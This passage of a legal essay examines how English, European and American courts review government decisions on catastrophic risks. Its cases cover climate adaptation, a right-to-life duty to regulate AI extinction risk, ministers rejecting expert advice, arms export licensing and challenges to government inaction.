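Friends of the Earth challenged the programme with two men already affected by climate change. Kevin Jordan's home in Hemsby, on the eroding Norfolk coast, was at risk when he brought the claim, and the council demolished it after a storm that winter. Doug Paulley, a wheelchair user whose health conditions make extreme heat dangerous, lives in a care home with no air conditioning in its communal rooms. The claimants argued that Articles 2 and 8, as the Court had interpreted them in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, required more specific objectives.

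In *R (Friends of the Earth Ltd) v SSEFRA* (2024), the King's Bench Division rejected the claim. Mr Justice Chamberlain reasoned that Strasbourg could supervise Switzerland's emission targets closely because states had agreed on a common goal, carbon neutrality by 2050, but that they had agreed on no such standard for adaptation. Neighbouring countries may have quite different needs, and a country that prepares badly mostly harms itself. States therefore have wide discretion in choosing objectives and even wider discretion in choosing policies. If the objectives were too weak, the remedy was political. The committee could say so publicly, and the minister would have to answer to Parliament.

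The claimants also complained that the minister had not properly considered the risk that his policies would fail, an argument that had succeeded against the Net Zero Strategy in 2022. It failed here because the adaptation objectives, unlike the carbon budgets, did not have to be numerical. The minister only had to clear what the judge called a low hurdle of rationality. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal, and in 2025 the claimants took their complaint to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

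### Whether Article 2 obliges states to regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues argue, partly from the right to life, that states must reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They rely on the European Convention and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that protects life in similar terms. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, said in a general comment on the right to life that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats, even if nobody dies. It also endorsed a precautionary approach to environmental damage.

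The article argues from this that a state must control companies whose activities endanger life, even though human rights law binds only states. The threat does not have to come from a person, since the Strasbourg court has applied Article 2 to natural disasters, and the victims can live outside the state where the danger starts. The right to life should also be effective in practice, which it would not be if states could wait until a catastrophe was imminent. Yuval Shany, the lead author of the general comment, compared waiting to shutting the stable door after the horse has bolted. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must assess the risks of AI and set up a legal framework for licensing, supervising and securing its development, but they leave the details of the regulation to others.

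The argument from effectiveness is a good one, because extinction would leave no survivors to sue and no second chance to legislate. A duty that begins only when the danger is obvious might therefore be worthless. The precedents give the argument less support. The committee endorsed precaution for environmental threats but did not extend it to technology in general. The article cites *Daniel Billy v Australia*, in which the committee considered a threat from rising seas 10 to 15 years away, as evidence that a threat need not be imminent. But the majority found no violation of the right to life, because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. The article also cites the Istanbul tip as a danger that had not yet materialised, but it had killed 39 people by the time the Court ruled.

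In Britain, Parliament has not written the UN Covenant into domestic law, so a minister is usually free to decide whether to consider it, as with the treaty in *Hurst*. A claimant there would therefore have to win under the European Convention.

Immediacy is a problem mainly for the operational duty. The climate ruling relaxed the requirement, but for a danger that the Court regarded as established and growing. Many experts take the risk of extinction from AI seriously, but others do not think it exists. In *Öneryıldız*, three experts could describe exactly how the explosion would happen and which equipment would prevent it. Evidence about a particular AI system, such as test results showing that it could help someone make a biological weapon, would be much closer to their report than a survey of researchers' fears would be.

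The framework duty suits the argument better. It applies to any activity, public or private, that may put lives at risk, and a state must have the framework in place before any particular person is in danger. A claimant would still need to persuade the court that developing advanced AI is a dangerous activity. So far the Court has applied that description to activities such as waste tips, toxic emissions and nuclear tests, which everyone already knew could kill. A court could still include AI, but it would be extending the law.

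The claim must also be brought by someone entitled to sue, which under the Human Rights Act means a victim of the unlawful act or someone who would become one. In *Brincat*, shipyard workers whose illnesses from asbestos were not life-threatening could not rely on Article 2. In a 1997 case about access to the courts, people living near a Swiss nuclear power station failed because they had not shown that renewing its licence put them in specific and imminent danger. A risk of extinction threatens everyone about equally, so it is hard for any one person to qualify as a victim. It seems perverse that a danger should be harder to challenge because it threatens more people, and the Strasbourg court avoided that result for climate change by letting associations sue. But Chamberlain read this as a special rule for climate cases, and in *Cannavacciuolo* the Court turned away the associations that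 had joined the claim, so a group concerned about AI could not count on being allowed to sue.

The climate ruling helps claimants on causation. If Britain had failed to regulate a company in London, it could not defend itself merely by saying that a company elsewhere might have built the same system. The claimant would need to show that regulation had a real prospect of reducing the danger. That is plausible for a developer based in Britain, but much less so for a system built in California, over which a British regulator may have little power beyond keeping it off the British market. A court can also speak of a country's share of the harm from climate change because scientists can measure each country's emissions, but AI has no equivalent measure.

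The state's freedom to choose its own measures is probably the greatest obstacle to an Article 2 claim over AI risk. States have not agreed on a numerical target for AI safety, so on Chamberlain's reasoning each would have wide latitude over its aims and methods. A government that had received specific warnings and done nothing would be in the same position as the authorities in Tyrnauz. One that had funded research, tested some systems and passed a modest law would be hard to sue successfully, even if most experts thought the law too weak. Druzin and colleagues may well be right that Article 2 requires some regulation of a sufficiently grave AI risk, but it is unlikely to require the regulation they would want.

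A claimant might have more success asking for information. After *Vilnes*, a state may have to make companies tell people exposed to a danger what the companies know about it, even while the science is unsettled. After *Greenpeace Nordic*, a state must assess a potentially dangerous activity, using the best available science, before authorising it. This duty to assess arises when a state gives permission, so in a country where developers need no licence to train or release an AI model, the government may never take a decision that triggers it.

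## When a minister may reject expert advice

A government that must assess a danger using the best available science has to consult scientists. How freely ministers can reject the advice depends mainly on what the law says about the adviser. Ministers may ignore some advice. They must seek other advice before acting, but need not follow it. They can overrule some advisers only for good reasons, and a few bodies make findings that are binding unless a court sets them aside.

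### The Jet Zero Strategy

In July 2022 Grant Shapps, then Transport Secretary, published a plan to cut the net emissions of British aviation to zero by 2050. It relied on cleaner fuels, more efficient aircraft and eventually planes with no emissions. The Climate Change Committee had repeatedly advised the government to limit demand for flights as well, for example by taxing frequent flyers or restricting airport expansion. In the committee's main scenario, passenger numbers would grow by 25 per cent from their 2018 level, compared with 64 per cent without limits.

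Shapps's officials took a middle position in April 2021, advising him not to limit demand straight away but to consult the public on limiting it as a last resort if the technology fell behind. They warned that the new fuels and aircraft were at an early stage and might not deliver the savings. Shapps refused, saying that he would never endorse managing demand, that he wanted to see more flying, and that "we must simply work for tech solutions".

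Two campaign groups challenged the aviation strategy and lost on every ground. In *Possible (The 10:10 Foundation) v Secretary of State for Transport* (2025), Lang held that the minister did not have to give the committee's advice significant weight. She followed *R (Global Feedback) v SSEFRA and anor* (2023), in which the Court of Appeal rejected campaigners' argument that the environment secretary must either give the committee's advice significant weight in his food strategy or provide cogent reasons for departing from it. After that ruling, Possible, one of the two groups, dropped a similar argument about reasons.

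Shapps had considered the advice. Lang thought he was entitled to disagree with it, since limiting flights was controversial and he rationally believed that technology offered an effective alternative. He also did not have to give reasons for refusing his officials' recommendation, because the refusal was only a preparatory step, 14 months before the final strategy. She said a duty to publish reasons for every such step would make everyday government unworkable. But she thought the consultation document might have been better with a few lines explaining why he had ruled out the committee's proposal.

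The campaigners also argued that no reasonable minister would adopt such a strategy without analysing its costs and benefits, because it made demands on business, such as having five sustainable-fuel plants under construction by 2025. Officials had asked the department's analysts in June 2021 whether they needed an analysis, and the analysts replied the same day that a consultation on a broad strategy did not require one. Lang held that this exchange satisfied the Tameside duty. The analysts' answer matched government guidance, and she found that the strategy's requirements fell on the government, which had to provide funding. The inquiry was very slight, but the ruling is narrow. HSF Kramer reads it as covering overarching strategies that contain no specific requirements with a significant effect on business. The department did analyse costs and benefits when it later proposed to make fuel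 suppliers cut emissions.

Both groups sought permission to appeal, and the Court of Appeal listed their applications for December 2025, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Group for Action on Leeds Bradford Airport v Secretary of State* (2025).

### Advice that ministers must ask for

The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 puts illegal drugs into three classes, which determine the penalties. Before asking Parliament to add a drug or move it to another class, the Home Secretary must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, an expert body, unless the council recommended the change. The Act does not require ministers to accept the council's advice, and they have often rejected it. In 2008 the council recommended leaving cannabis in Class C, the lowest, but the government moved it to Class B the following January. In March 2023 the council advised against bringing nitrous oxide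 (laughing gas) under the Act, but the government made it a Class C drug that November.

The duty to consult still constrains the minister, because consultation has to be genuine. The standard requirements come from a 1985 case about school closures in Brent, and the Supreme Court endorsed them in 2014. The authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow them enough time, and conscientiously take their answers into account. A Home Secretary who sent the council a finished order on Friday and put it before Parliament on Monday would probably fail several of these requirements.

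If an authority skips a compulsory consultation, a court can refuse to enforce the resulting decision. In a 1972 case, a minister had to consult employers' organisations before making an order that imposed a training levy. His letter to the Mushroom Growers' Association never arrived, and the court held that the order did not bind the association's members. The growers did not have to show that their views would have changed the decision.

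### Advice that needs good reasons to reject

Natural England advises the government on wildlife and landscape. A planning authority must consult it before approving a project that might significantly affect certain protected habitats. In a 2013 case brought by Shadwell Estates, a Norfolk landowner, the High Court said authorities should give Natural England's views great weight and need cogent and compelling reasons to depart from them. A council that rejects the advice therefore has to explain what is wrong with it, while legal challenges to a council that follows it usually fail.

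The difference comes from the advisers' legal roles rather than their expertise, as the Climate Change Committee is no less expert than Natural England. The law gives Natural England a part in the particular decision, but no statute gave the committee a part in the aviation strategy. The committee's position is much stronger when the government sets a carbon budget, because the Climate Change Act requires the minister to obtain its advice, take it into account, and publish reasons for choosing a different level from the one it recommended.

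Courts' fullest explanations of what counts as a good reason come from cases about the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates complaints that government departments have treated people badly. Between 1996 and 2004 the Department for Work and Pensions published leaflets encouraging people to stay in company pension schemes. According to Landmark Chambers' *R (Bradley and others) v Secretary of State for Work & Pensions*, the leaflets did not warn readers that they could lose their pensions if their scheme was wound up. In March 2006 the ombudsman found that the leaflets were misleading and that this amounted to maladministration, but the minister rejected the finding.

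In *Bradley and Others, Regina (on the Application of) v Secretary of State* (2007), the High Court ruled that the ombudsman's findings of fact bound the Secretary of State unless they were flawed or irrational. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2008, holding that he could reject a finding, but only for cogent reasons. Preferring another view, even a rational one, was not enough. Under that test, he had acted unlawfully in rejecting the finding about the leaflets.

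The *Bradley* test is much stricter than the Wednesbury test. Two reasonable people could read the same leaflet and disagree about whether it was misleading. Under Wednesbury, the minister would win because his reading was reasonable, but under *Bradley* he has to show why the ombudsman's reading was wrong. The judges reasoned that Parliament had given the ombudsman the job of finding maladministration, so a minister who merely substituted his own opinion would be undoing Parliament's choice.

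The stricter test applies to the ombudsman's findings, and much less to her recommendations. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 13 notes on key cases* quotes the court's view that a minister must justify refusing a recommended remedy "in the parliamentary arena". In *Equitable Members Action Group v Her Majesty’s Treasury* (2009), a case about the regulation of an insurer that had nearly collapsed, the High Court applied *Bradley* directly to the government's rejection of findings, but not to its refusal to set up the compensation scheme the ombudsman had recommended.

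### Findings that bind

English local councils have less freedom than ministers to reject an ombudsman's findings. If the local government ombudsman finds maladministration, a council must accept the finding unless it persuades a court to quash it. According to Mondaq, the High Court drew on the local government cases in its 2007 ruling on the pension leaflets.

Some decisions bind ministers too. The Pensions Ombudsman, who is separate from the Parliamentary Ombudsman, decides disputes about pension schemes. When the Deputy Pensions Ombudsman ruled on a complaint by Alison Marshall in 2007, the Health Secretary had to appeal to the High Court to challenge the ruling and could not simply reject it. Briggs decided the appeal in *Secretary of State for Health v Marshall*.

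Like courts, these bodies mostly decide what happened and whether it was wrong. Scientific advisers make predictions and recommend policies, and legislatures have rarely made the advisers' conclusions binding.

### The Clean Air Act's science committee

American law has a well-developed requirement that agencies explain their disagreements with scientists. The EPA sets national limits for common air pollutants, and the Clean Air Act gives it a committee of seven scientific advisers. If the agency proposes a limit that differs in any important respect from the committee's recommendation, it must say why.

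In 2006 the EPA kept its annual limit for fine-particle air pollution at 15 micrograms per cubic metre, although its scientific advisory committee had recommended 13 or 14. In 2009 the D.C. Circuit sent the limit back to the agency because it had not adequately explained why 15 would protect vulnerable groups such as children.

Four years later the same court upheld the main ozone limit of 75 parts per billion, although the committee had recommended 60 to 70. The judges could not tell how much of the committee's recommendation rested on evidence and how much on its opinion about the right margin of safety. The Act leaves that margin to the EPA, so the agency had less to explain in rejecting the committee's range. Advisers who want an agency to engage with their science should therefore separate their scientific findings from their policy preferences.

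A duty to answer a committee is also worth less if the government can choose who sits on it. Malone and Malone's *ACIP Goes Back to Court* points out that the Biden administration replaced the members of the Clean Air Act committee in 2021 and the Trump administration removed their successors in 2025. A court rejected a claim that the 2021 changes had left the EPA's committees unfairly balanced. A similar claim about another federal committee, which advises on vaccines, has so far succeeded. Robert Malone, who co-wrote the paper, was among the members appointed to that committee in 2025.

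### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. Several federal laws, including those on insurance cover, depend on its recommendations. In June 2025 the Health Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members and appointed others. On 5 January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11, without going through even the new committee.

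The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March Judge Brian Murphy suspended the new schedule, the appointments of 13 committee members and the votes they had taken. Your Local Epidemiologist's *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*, which welcomed the order, lists his three grounds. The CDC had bypassed the committee, which it was legally required to use. The committee was not "fairly balanced", as the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires, since only about six of its 15 members had meaningful expertise in vaccines. And the government had barely explained the new schedule beyond citing a presidential memo, so the change was arbitrary. The order is provisional, and the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026) says the appointments "likely" broke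 the law.

None of this obliges the CDC to do what the committee recommends. The Defender's *How a Gaggle of Vaccine Trade Groups Got a Federal Judge* complains that the agency cannot now change the schedule at all, because it may not act without the committee and the committee may not meet. The Defender belongs to Children's Health Defense, a group critical of vaccines that has tried to join the case, but the problem is real. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* describes a man who was charged $40 for a newly approved flu vaccine because his insurer would not cover it without the committee's recommendation. But the deadlock results from the suspended appointments, not from the duty to consult. Kennedy could appoint better-qualified members, but his lawyers say the plaintiffs would challenge any new committee too.

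The government appealed only against the suspension of the appointments, according to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Cyprus Mail, 2026). At the hearing in Boston on 6 October, some of the three appeal judges doubted whether Murphy had the power to suspend the appointments. The statute he used lets a court postpone the date a decision takes effect, but these appointments had already taken effect. *The ACIP Case Gets Stranger* (Malone and Malone) reports that the paediatricians' lawyer argued it made no sense to let an unlawful committee meet. Chief Judge David Barron replied that it might not make sense, but asked who it would hurt.

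The appeal was still pending in late October, when the health department invited nominations for new members, according to The Defender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*. A separate lawsuit by a group of states was also under way. The old childhood schedule will stay in force for now even if the government wins its appeal, because it did not challenge that part of the order.

### When the experts disagree

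Judges rarely choose between rival experts. In the aviation case, the department's analysts assumed that sustainable fuel would meet half of demand by 2050, whereas the Climate Change Committee's main scenario assumed a quarter. The department answered that the committee's scenarios ranged from 5 to 95 per cent and that some of the department's evidence was more recent. Lang did not say whose forecast was better. The analysts had looked at the evidence and reached a view that a minister could rationally accept.

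In a 1989 case about a dam in Oregon, the US Supreme Court similarly held that an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts, even if a judge finds opposing views more persuasive. EU institutions have to do more if they reject their own scientific committee's advice, since *Pfizer* requires them to give reasons of a matching scientific standard.

A minister's decision is much more vulnerable to legal challenge if no expert supports a factual claim on which it depends. If Shapps's analysts had all agreed with the committee that technology would fall short, he could hardly have claimed that he rationally believed it would be enough. He might still have decided that cheap flights mattered more than the target, but he would have had to defend that choice openly. Ministers therefore have a reason to look for an expert who agrees with them, and a court that will not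 choose between experts can do little to prevent this unless a statute sets standards for who may advise.

### Elected ministers and unelected advisers

The democratic argument for letting ministers refuse advice is that most advice combines facts with values. A climate scientist knows more than a minister about what aircraft do to the atmosphere, but has no special authority on how much it matters that a family can afford to visit relatives abroad. Ministers have to weigh the one subject an adviser answers for against everything else, and voters can remove only the ministers. Malone News' *The Administrative State vs. The People's Mandate* accuses Murphy of obstructing reforms that the administration had a mandate to make. A strict duty to explain could also lead ministers to ask fewer questions or appoint more agreeable advisers.

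But a duty to give reasons leaves the decision with the minister. Legislatures are elected too, and they created many of these advisory bodies, so a minister who rejects a body's advice without explanation is disregarding a democratic choice. Voters also need the reasons to judge the refusal. Shapps's reply to his officials combined a value judgment, that people should fly more, with a prediction, that technology would solve the problem. He was entitled to the value judgment and could answer for it at an election. But his officials had told him they could not guarantee the prediction, and a voter who did not know that could not judge how much risk he was taking.

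*Bradley* suggests a sensible compromise, in which a minister needs good reasons to reject a finding, but whether to follow a recommendation is a political decision. Suppose an official safety body tells a minister that a dam has a 1-in-100 chance of bursting within ten years, and recommends closing it. The minister should be free to keep the dam open because the region needs the electricity, but should have to explain any decision to treat the chance as 1 in 10,000. English law does not generally require that explanation. Unless the adviser has a special legal status, the minister needs only a rational basis for the lower figure, and the support of one qualified expert may be enough.

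## Whether higher stakes call for stricter review

The support of one expert can be enough to defend a minister's decision about a dam. English law gives courts reasons both for and against requiring more when a decision could kill a million people. Judges examine a decision more closely when it threatens someone's life or fundamental rights, and less closely when it concerns defence, diplomacy or broad policy. Decisions about catastrophic risks often fall into both categories.

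### Anxious scrutiny

In the 1980s the Home Office refused to let Musisi stay in Britain and proposed to return him to Kenya. He said that Kenya would at once remove him to Uganda, where he would be killed. Musisi complained that officials had not tried to verify this, according to a lecture by Lord Sumption published by the UK Supreme Court (2014). The House of Lords ruled for him in 1987, in *Regina v Secretary of State for the Home Department ex parte Bugdaycay*. Lord Bridge said that the basis of a decision that may put a life at risk "calls for the most anxious scrutiny". Lord Templeman agreed, and spoke of the court's special responsibility when it examines "the decision-making process". The judges found fault with how officials had dealt with the danger, and did not have to decide for themselves whether Kenya was safe.

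In *R v Ministry of Defence, ex parte Smith* (1996), four people whom the armed forces had discharged because they were gay challenged the ban on gay people serving. In the Court of Appeal, Sir Thomas Bingham accepted that the more a decision interferes with human rights, the more justification a court will require. But he added that judges must be more hesitant to find a decision irrational when it involves a lot of policy or lies far from their ordinary experience, and the court upheld the ban. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the ban in 1999, partly because the English judges had set the threshold for irrationality so high that they could hardly consider whether the ban was justified.

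In *Kennedy v The Charity Commission* (2014), a journalist sought papers from an inquiry into a charitable appeal founded by a politician. The UK Supreme Court rejected his claim under the Freedom of Information Act by five votes to two, but the majority said he could request the papers outside the Act and seek judicial review if the Commission refused. Lord Mance wrote that the common law no longer applies one rigid test of irrationality to every decision. Administrative Law Matters' *Judicial Review of Administrative Action is Always Interesting* points out that the interests at stake would be central to a review of any refusal. How closely a court examines the reasons and evidence behind a decision (the intensity of review) therefore depends on the context.

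None of these cases settles how strictly courts should review a decision when the danger is to everyone. Protecting a whole city usually means giving up something else that people want, and judges are reluctant to supervise such trade-offs. Yet it would be strange for a court to review a decision more strictly when it puts one asylum seeker at risk than when it puts a city at risk. Two disputes about arms exports show how courts handle decisions that involve both many lives and national security.

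### The empty column

Britain continued to license arms sales to Saudi Arabia after Saudi-led air strikes on Yemen began in March 2015. British policy barred ministers from granting a licence if there was a "clear risk" that the items might be used in a serious violation of international humanitarian law, the rules of war that protect civilians.

The Ministry of Defence kept a database of alleged violations, called the Tracker, which listed 251 incidents by January 2017. At first it had a column headed "IHL breach?" for officials' assessment of each incident, but they never filled it in. In about July 2016 they decided to drop the heading, and no document recorded why. Ministers meanwhile renewed the licences on advice that the decision was "finely balanced".

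Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), a pressure group, took the government to court. The government argued that it was predicting future conduct and did not need to rule on the past. It was in close contact with the Saudi military, had offered it training, and had received assurances that the Saudis were complying with the law. The High Court accepted this argument in 2017 and said that judges should be especially cautious about overturning a finely balanced decision that experts had reached with care.

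The Court of Appeal's *Campaign Against Arms Trade v The Secretary of State for International Trade* (2019) reversed that ruling. The judges said the threshold for irrationality was deliberately high and they owed the minister considerable respect, but they still thought it irrational not to ask whether there had been a pattern of violations. Officials might be unable to reach an answer for every incident, but "at least the attempt had to be made". The government was relying on training and assurances, and it needed to know whether violations had continued to tell if these were working. The court left the assessment of future risk to the minister. It also rejected the argument that he should have asked three specific questions about Saudi law and courts, because he could reasonably concentrate on other things.

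The minister had to take the decisions again. According to CAAT, Liz Truss, by then the trade secretary, told Parliament in July 2020 that any violations had been "isolated". The government restarted licensing, and the High Court dismissed a second challenge in June 2023, as the government reported in *Notices to exporters 2023/10* (2023).

### Parts for the F-35

In September 2024 Britain's business secretary suspended licences for arms that Israel might use in Gaza. The government had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with international humanitarian law there. But he exempted parts for the F-35 fighter unless they were identifiably going to Israel. Eight countries run the F-35 programme, and Israel can draw on the programme's shared pool of spares. The defence secretary advised that Britain could not keep its parts from Israel without disrupting the whole fleet, which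 NATO relies on against Russia. He also advised that even a brief disruption would have a "profound impact on international peace and security".

Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exemption. Most of its arguments concerned international law, but one concerned the government's inquiry. Al-Haq argued that the government had described in detail the harm that suspending the exports would do, but had made no comparable estimate of how likely or grave the violations in Gaza would be.

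In *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2025), the High Court refused permission for the claim. It placed the minister's decision at or near the most deferential end of a range running from routine immigration and benefits cases to national security. It held that the minister could rationally think that no estimate of the harm in Gaza would have outweighed the consequences of suspension. On the separate question of whether to send Israel a political signal by suspending other licences too, the court said that the threshold for showing that a matter is obviously material was "exceptionally high".

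The two claims ended differently less because of deference than because of how the missing information could have affected each decision. The Court of Appeal also deferred in the Yemen case, and judges read secret evidence in both cases. In the Yemen case, a finding that Saudi violations were continuing could have tipped a balanced decision, and if it had established a clear risk, the policy would have forbidden the licences. In the F-35 case, the government had already made the damaging finding about Israel and had openly departed from its policy because of a competing danger.

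That reasoning depends on the claim that no estimate could have mattered, which the appeal judges described differently. Lady Justice Andrews, who refused permission on this point, noted that the government had not argued that the risks of suspension could never be outweighed. She thought the answer was obvious on these facts. In the Court of Appeal's *Al-Haq v Secretary Of State for Business and Trade* (2025), Lord Justice Dingemans said the government's case was that its reasons would outweigh the risk of violations, whatever that risk was. CAAT (2025) objected that this sets no upper limit on the crimes the government would tolerate. If there is a limit, someone has to judge that the harm falls below it, which seems hard to do without at least a rough estimate.

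The ruling may not reach far beyond its facts. At an earlier stage, a judge had excluded Al-Haq's main attack on the government's method for assessing violations, so no court ruled on it. Lawyers should not normally cite a refusal of permission, such as this one, unless it states a new legal principle. In January 2026, in a case brought for American musicians, the High Court distinguished *Al-Haq* as a case about high policy, according to an extract in vLex's copy of the *Al-Haq* judgment.

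### What an inquiry is worth

Decision theory gives a reason to expect more inquiry when more is at stake. Suppose that a minister must choose between two designs for a flood barrier and, on the present evidence, has a 10 per cent chance of choosing the wrong one. A study costing 50 would reduce that chance to 4 per cent. The net value of the study is the reduction of 6 percentage points multiplied by the cost of an error, minus the 50 spent on the study.

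If the wrong barrier would cost 100:

$$(0.10 - 0.04) \times 100 - 50 = -44$$

If it would cost 100,000:

$$(0.10 - 0.04) \times 100{,}000 - 50 = 5{,}950$$

The same study is well worth its cost only in the second case, although the minister is no more uncertain there than in the first. A court that expected the same amount of research in both would require too much in the first case or too little in the second.

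The argument has two limits. A study is worth nothing if no result would change the minister's choice, which is roughly why Al-Haq lost. A cheap way to avoid the danger also limits what a study can save. If the minister could move everyone out of the flood's path for 500, no study could save her more than that, and she might do better to move them straight away.

The calculation shows what a sensible minister would do, but judges are needed only if ministers would otherwise do less. They might well do less, because skipping a study saves money this year, while the disaster will probably happen under a successor or not at all. Officials also have little chance to learn from experience about a danger that has never occurred.

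### Posner, Sunstein and Johnson

Richard Posner, an American legal scholar and federal appeals judge, argued in *Catastrophe* (2004) that governments should apply cost-benefit analysis to extreme risks even when the numbers are rough. One of his examples was a particle collider on Long Island. He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion and assumed a 1-in-10-million chance each year that the collider would cause it, which gives an expected cost of $60 million a year to weigh against the value of the research.

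Posner suggested working backwards from government spending when nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe. A government that spends $6 million a year to eliminate a risk of losing $600 trillion is acting as if the yearly chance of that loss were 1 in 100 million, and people can then ask whether that figure is believable. He also proposed a federal board with the power to forbid experiments that posed an undue risk to human survival.

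Cass Sunstein, a law professor, objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, since regulating and failing to regulate both carry risks. He proposed a narrower Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. Under it, regulators should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, while still considering what the precautions cost and what new risks they create. The principle works well when one option could at worst bankrupt an industry and the other could kill millions, but it gives little guidance when both could kill millions.

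Posner and Sunstein wrote mostly for governments, while Eric Johnson, also a law professor, wrote for judges. His paper *The Black Hole Case* (2009) discusses the lawsuits that tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider, including the one in Hawaii. A judge asked for an injunction usually compares the harm on each side. If the alleged harm is the end of the world, even a minute probability seems to outweigh any harm on the other side, so the comparison no longer helps the judge decide. But a judge who simply believes the laboratory's physicists is not testing their case.

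Johnson argued that judges should examine how people produced the safety assessment. They can ask whether the underlying theory is settled, how likely the calculations are to contain a mistake, whether the organisation discouraged doubt, and whether the assessors stood to gain. CERN's assessors were physicists whose colleagues wanted the collider, and their argument about black holes had changed as the theory changed. Neither fact shows that they were wrong, and almost any expert has some stake in their own field. But these matters affect how far a court should trust a very small probability, and it can investigate them without learning particle physics.

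### The case for leaving it to ministers

One argument against stricter review is that courts are poorly equipped to assess an unprecedented danger on which experts disagree. An English judge usually hears a judicial review over a few days, mainly on written evidence. The difficulty of assessing such dangers in court is why the US Supreme Court told judges in *Baltimore Gas* to be at their most deferential at the frontiers of science. When the stakes are high, a judge's mistake could also do as much harm as a minister's.

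Delay can also be catastrophic. Suppose that the barrier study takes a year and that the old barrier has a 10 per cent chance of failing in that time, again at a cost of 100,000. Waiting then has an expected cost of 10,000, so the study, which seemed to be worth 5,950, would leave the country 4,050 worse off. A court that considered only what the minister did not know would still order the study. Emergency vaccines and replacements for coal power raise the same problem, because people die while officials gather more evidence.

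Strict review also helps anyone who wants delay. The file on any large decision has gaps, and an opponent with money can pay someone to find them. If judges reviewed decisions more strictly whenever a claimant alleged a catastrophe, objectors would have a reason to allege one. Manufacturers could use the same rule against safety regulators, as they already use the EU duty of careful examination. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued that close review by American courts had pushed the car safety agency away from making rules and towards recalling defective cars, which they thought saved fewer lives. Later researchers who counted rules across the federal government found less evidence of a general slowdown, so this effect may be smaller than critics of strict review suppose.

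### Stricter about the inquiry, not the choice

As a compromise, judges could examine the inquiry more closely as the stakes rise but leave the choice to the minister. Lord Bridge did something close to this in Musisi's case, as did the Court of Appeal in the Yemen case. This approach meets much of the objection about expertise, because the judges in the Yemen case could see that officials had left a column empty without understanding air warfare. It also fits the calculation, since higher stakes make it more valuable to find out which barrier is better without favouring either one.

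The compromise does less to address delay, because a court that requires another study is choosing to wait for its result. After CAAT won, just over a year passed before Truss announced the outcome of the government's review, and then the exports resumed. A year's delay to a vaccine could kill many people. When judges decide whether the minister should have made an inquiry, they would therefore have to consider how long it takes and what might happen in the meantime.

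Ministers could also escape the stricter duty by claiming that nothing would have changed their minds. That claim is sometimes true, but a court could reasonably accept it only if the minister had considered the point at the time and recorded the reason. In the F-35 case, the High Court called it "obvious" that the minister thought the risks of suspension far greater. It would have had stronger evidence in a written explanation of why no realistic estimate of the harm in Gaza would matter, which need not have taken long to write.

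In English law, the existing test for the inquiry duty already requires more when the stakes are higher, because a reasonable authority would want to know more before putting a city at risk than before closing a footpath. Tomlinson and colleagues note that claimants increasingly rely on this duty in national security cases. A stricter test would matter mainly in doubtful cases, where the judge would decide whether the inquiry was good enough, rather than whether a reasonable minister could have thought it was. That seems justified when the harm would be irreversible and the inquiry would be quick, but it is much harder to defend when the inquiry would take years and waiting is itself dangerous.

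## Inaction, standing and what a successful challenge achieves

A judge can examine a minister's inquiry only if the minister made a decision or had a legal duty to make one. The duties to inquire and to consider apply when somebody exercises a power, so if a government leaves a subject alone, the courts usually have nothing to examine, even if ministers never read a report about a danger it poses.

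### Governments that decide nothing

Ministers in the United Kingdom have no general duty to propose new laws. In 2008 the businessman Stuart Wheeler challenged the government's refusal to hold a referendum he said it had promised on an EU treaty. The High Court rejected his claim, partly because a referendum needed an Act of Parliament, and a judge who ordered a minister to introduce a bill would be interfering in Parliament's business. Under the Human Rights Act, a public authority can breach a Convention right by failing to act, but the Act excludes a failure to put legislation before Parliament. So even if Article 2 obliges Britain to pass a law about a dangerous technology, no British court can order ministers to propose one.

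Ministers have less freedom once Parliament has given them a power. An Act of 1988 created a compensation scheme for victims of crime and let the Home Secretary choose when it would start. A later Home Secretary decided never to start it and introduced a cheaper scheme instead. In 1995 the House of Lords held by three votes to two that he did not have to start the scheme, but had to keep considering whether to and could not rule it out for good. A minister with an unused power to control a hazard may well have the same modest duty.

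A statutory deadline is much more useful to a claimant. Britain had to bring nitrogen dioxide in its air below a legal limit by 2010, but many areas still exceeded it years later. In 2015 the Supreme Court ordered the environment secretary to produce a new plan by the end of the year. ClientEarth, the environmental law group that had sued, then challenged that plan and its successor, and the High Court found fault with both.

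American courts are wary of ordering agencies to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using the drugs, because it had never approved them for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law, since an agency has to choose which violations deserve its limited staff and money. A claimant can overcome the presumption if the statute sets rules for when the agency should enforce it. The Court left open a claim against a policy so extreme that it amounted to the agency abandoning its statutory duties.

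In *Norton v. SUWA* (2004), a conservation group complained that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles damage land in Utah, although a statute required it to keep the land fit to become protected wilderness. The Supreme Court unanimously held that judges can compel only a "discrete" action that the law requires an agency to take. The statute required a result but let the Bureau choose how to achieve it, and a judge who enforced that duty would end up managing the land. Under this rule, a claimant could enforce a duty to publish a safety rule by June, but not a duty to keep the public safe.

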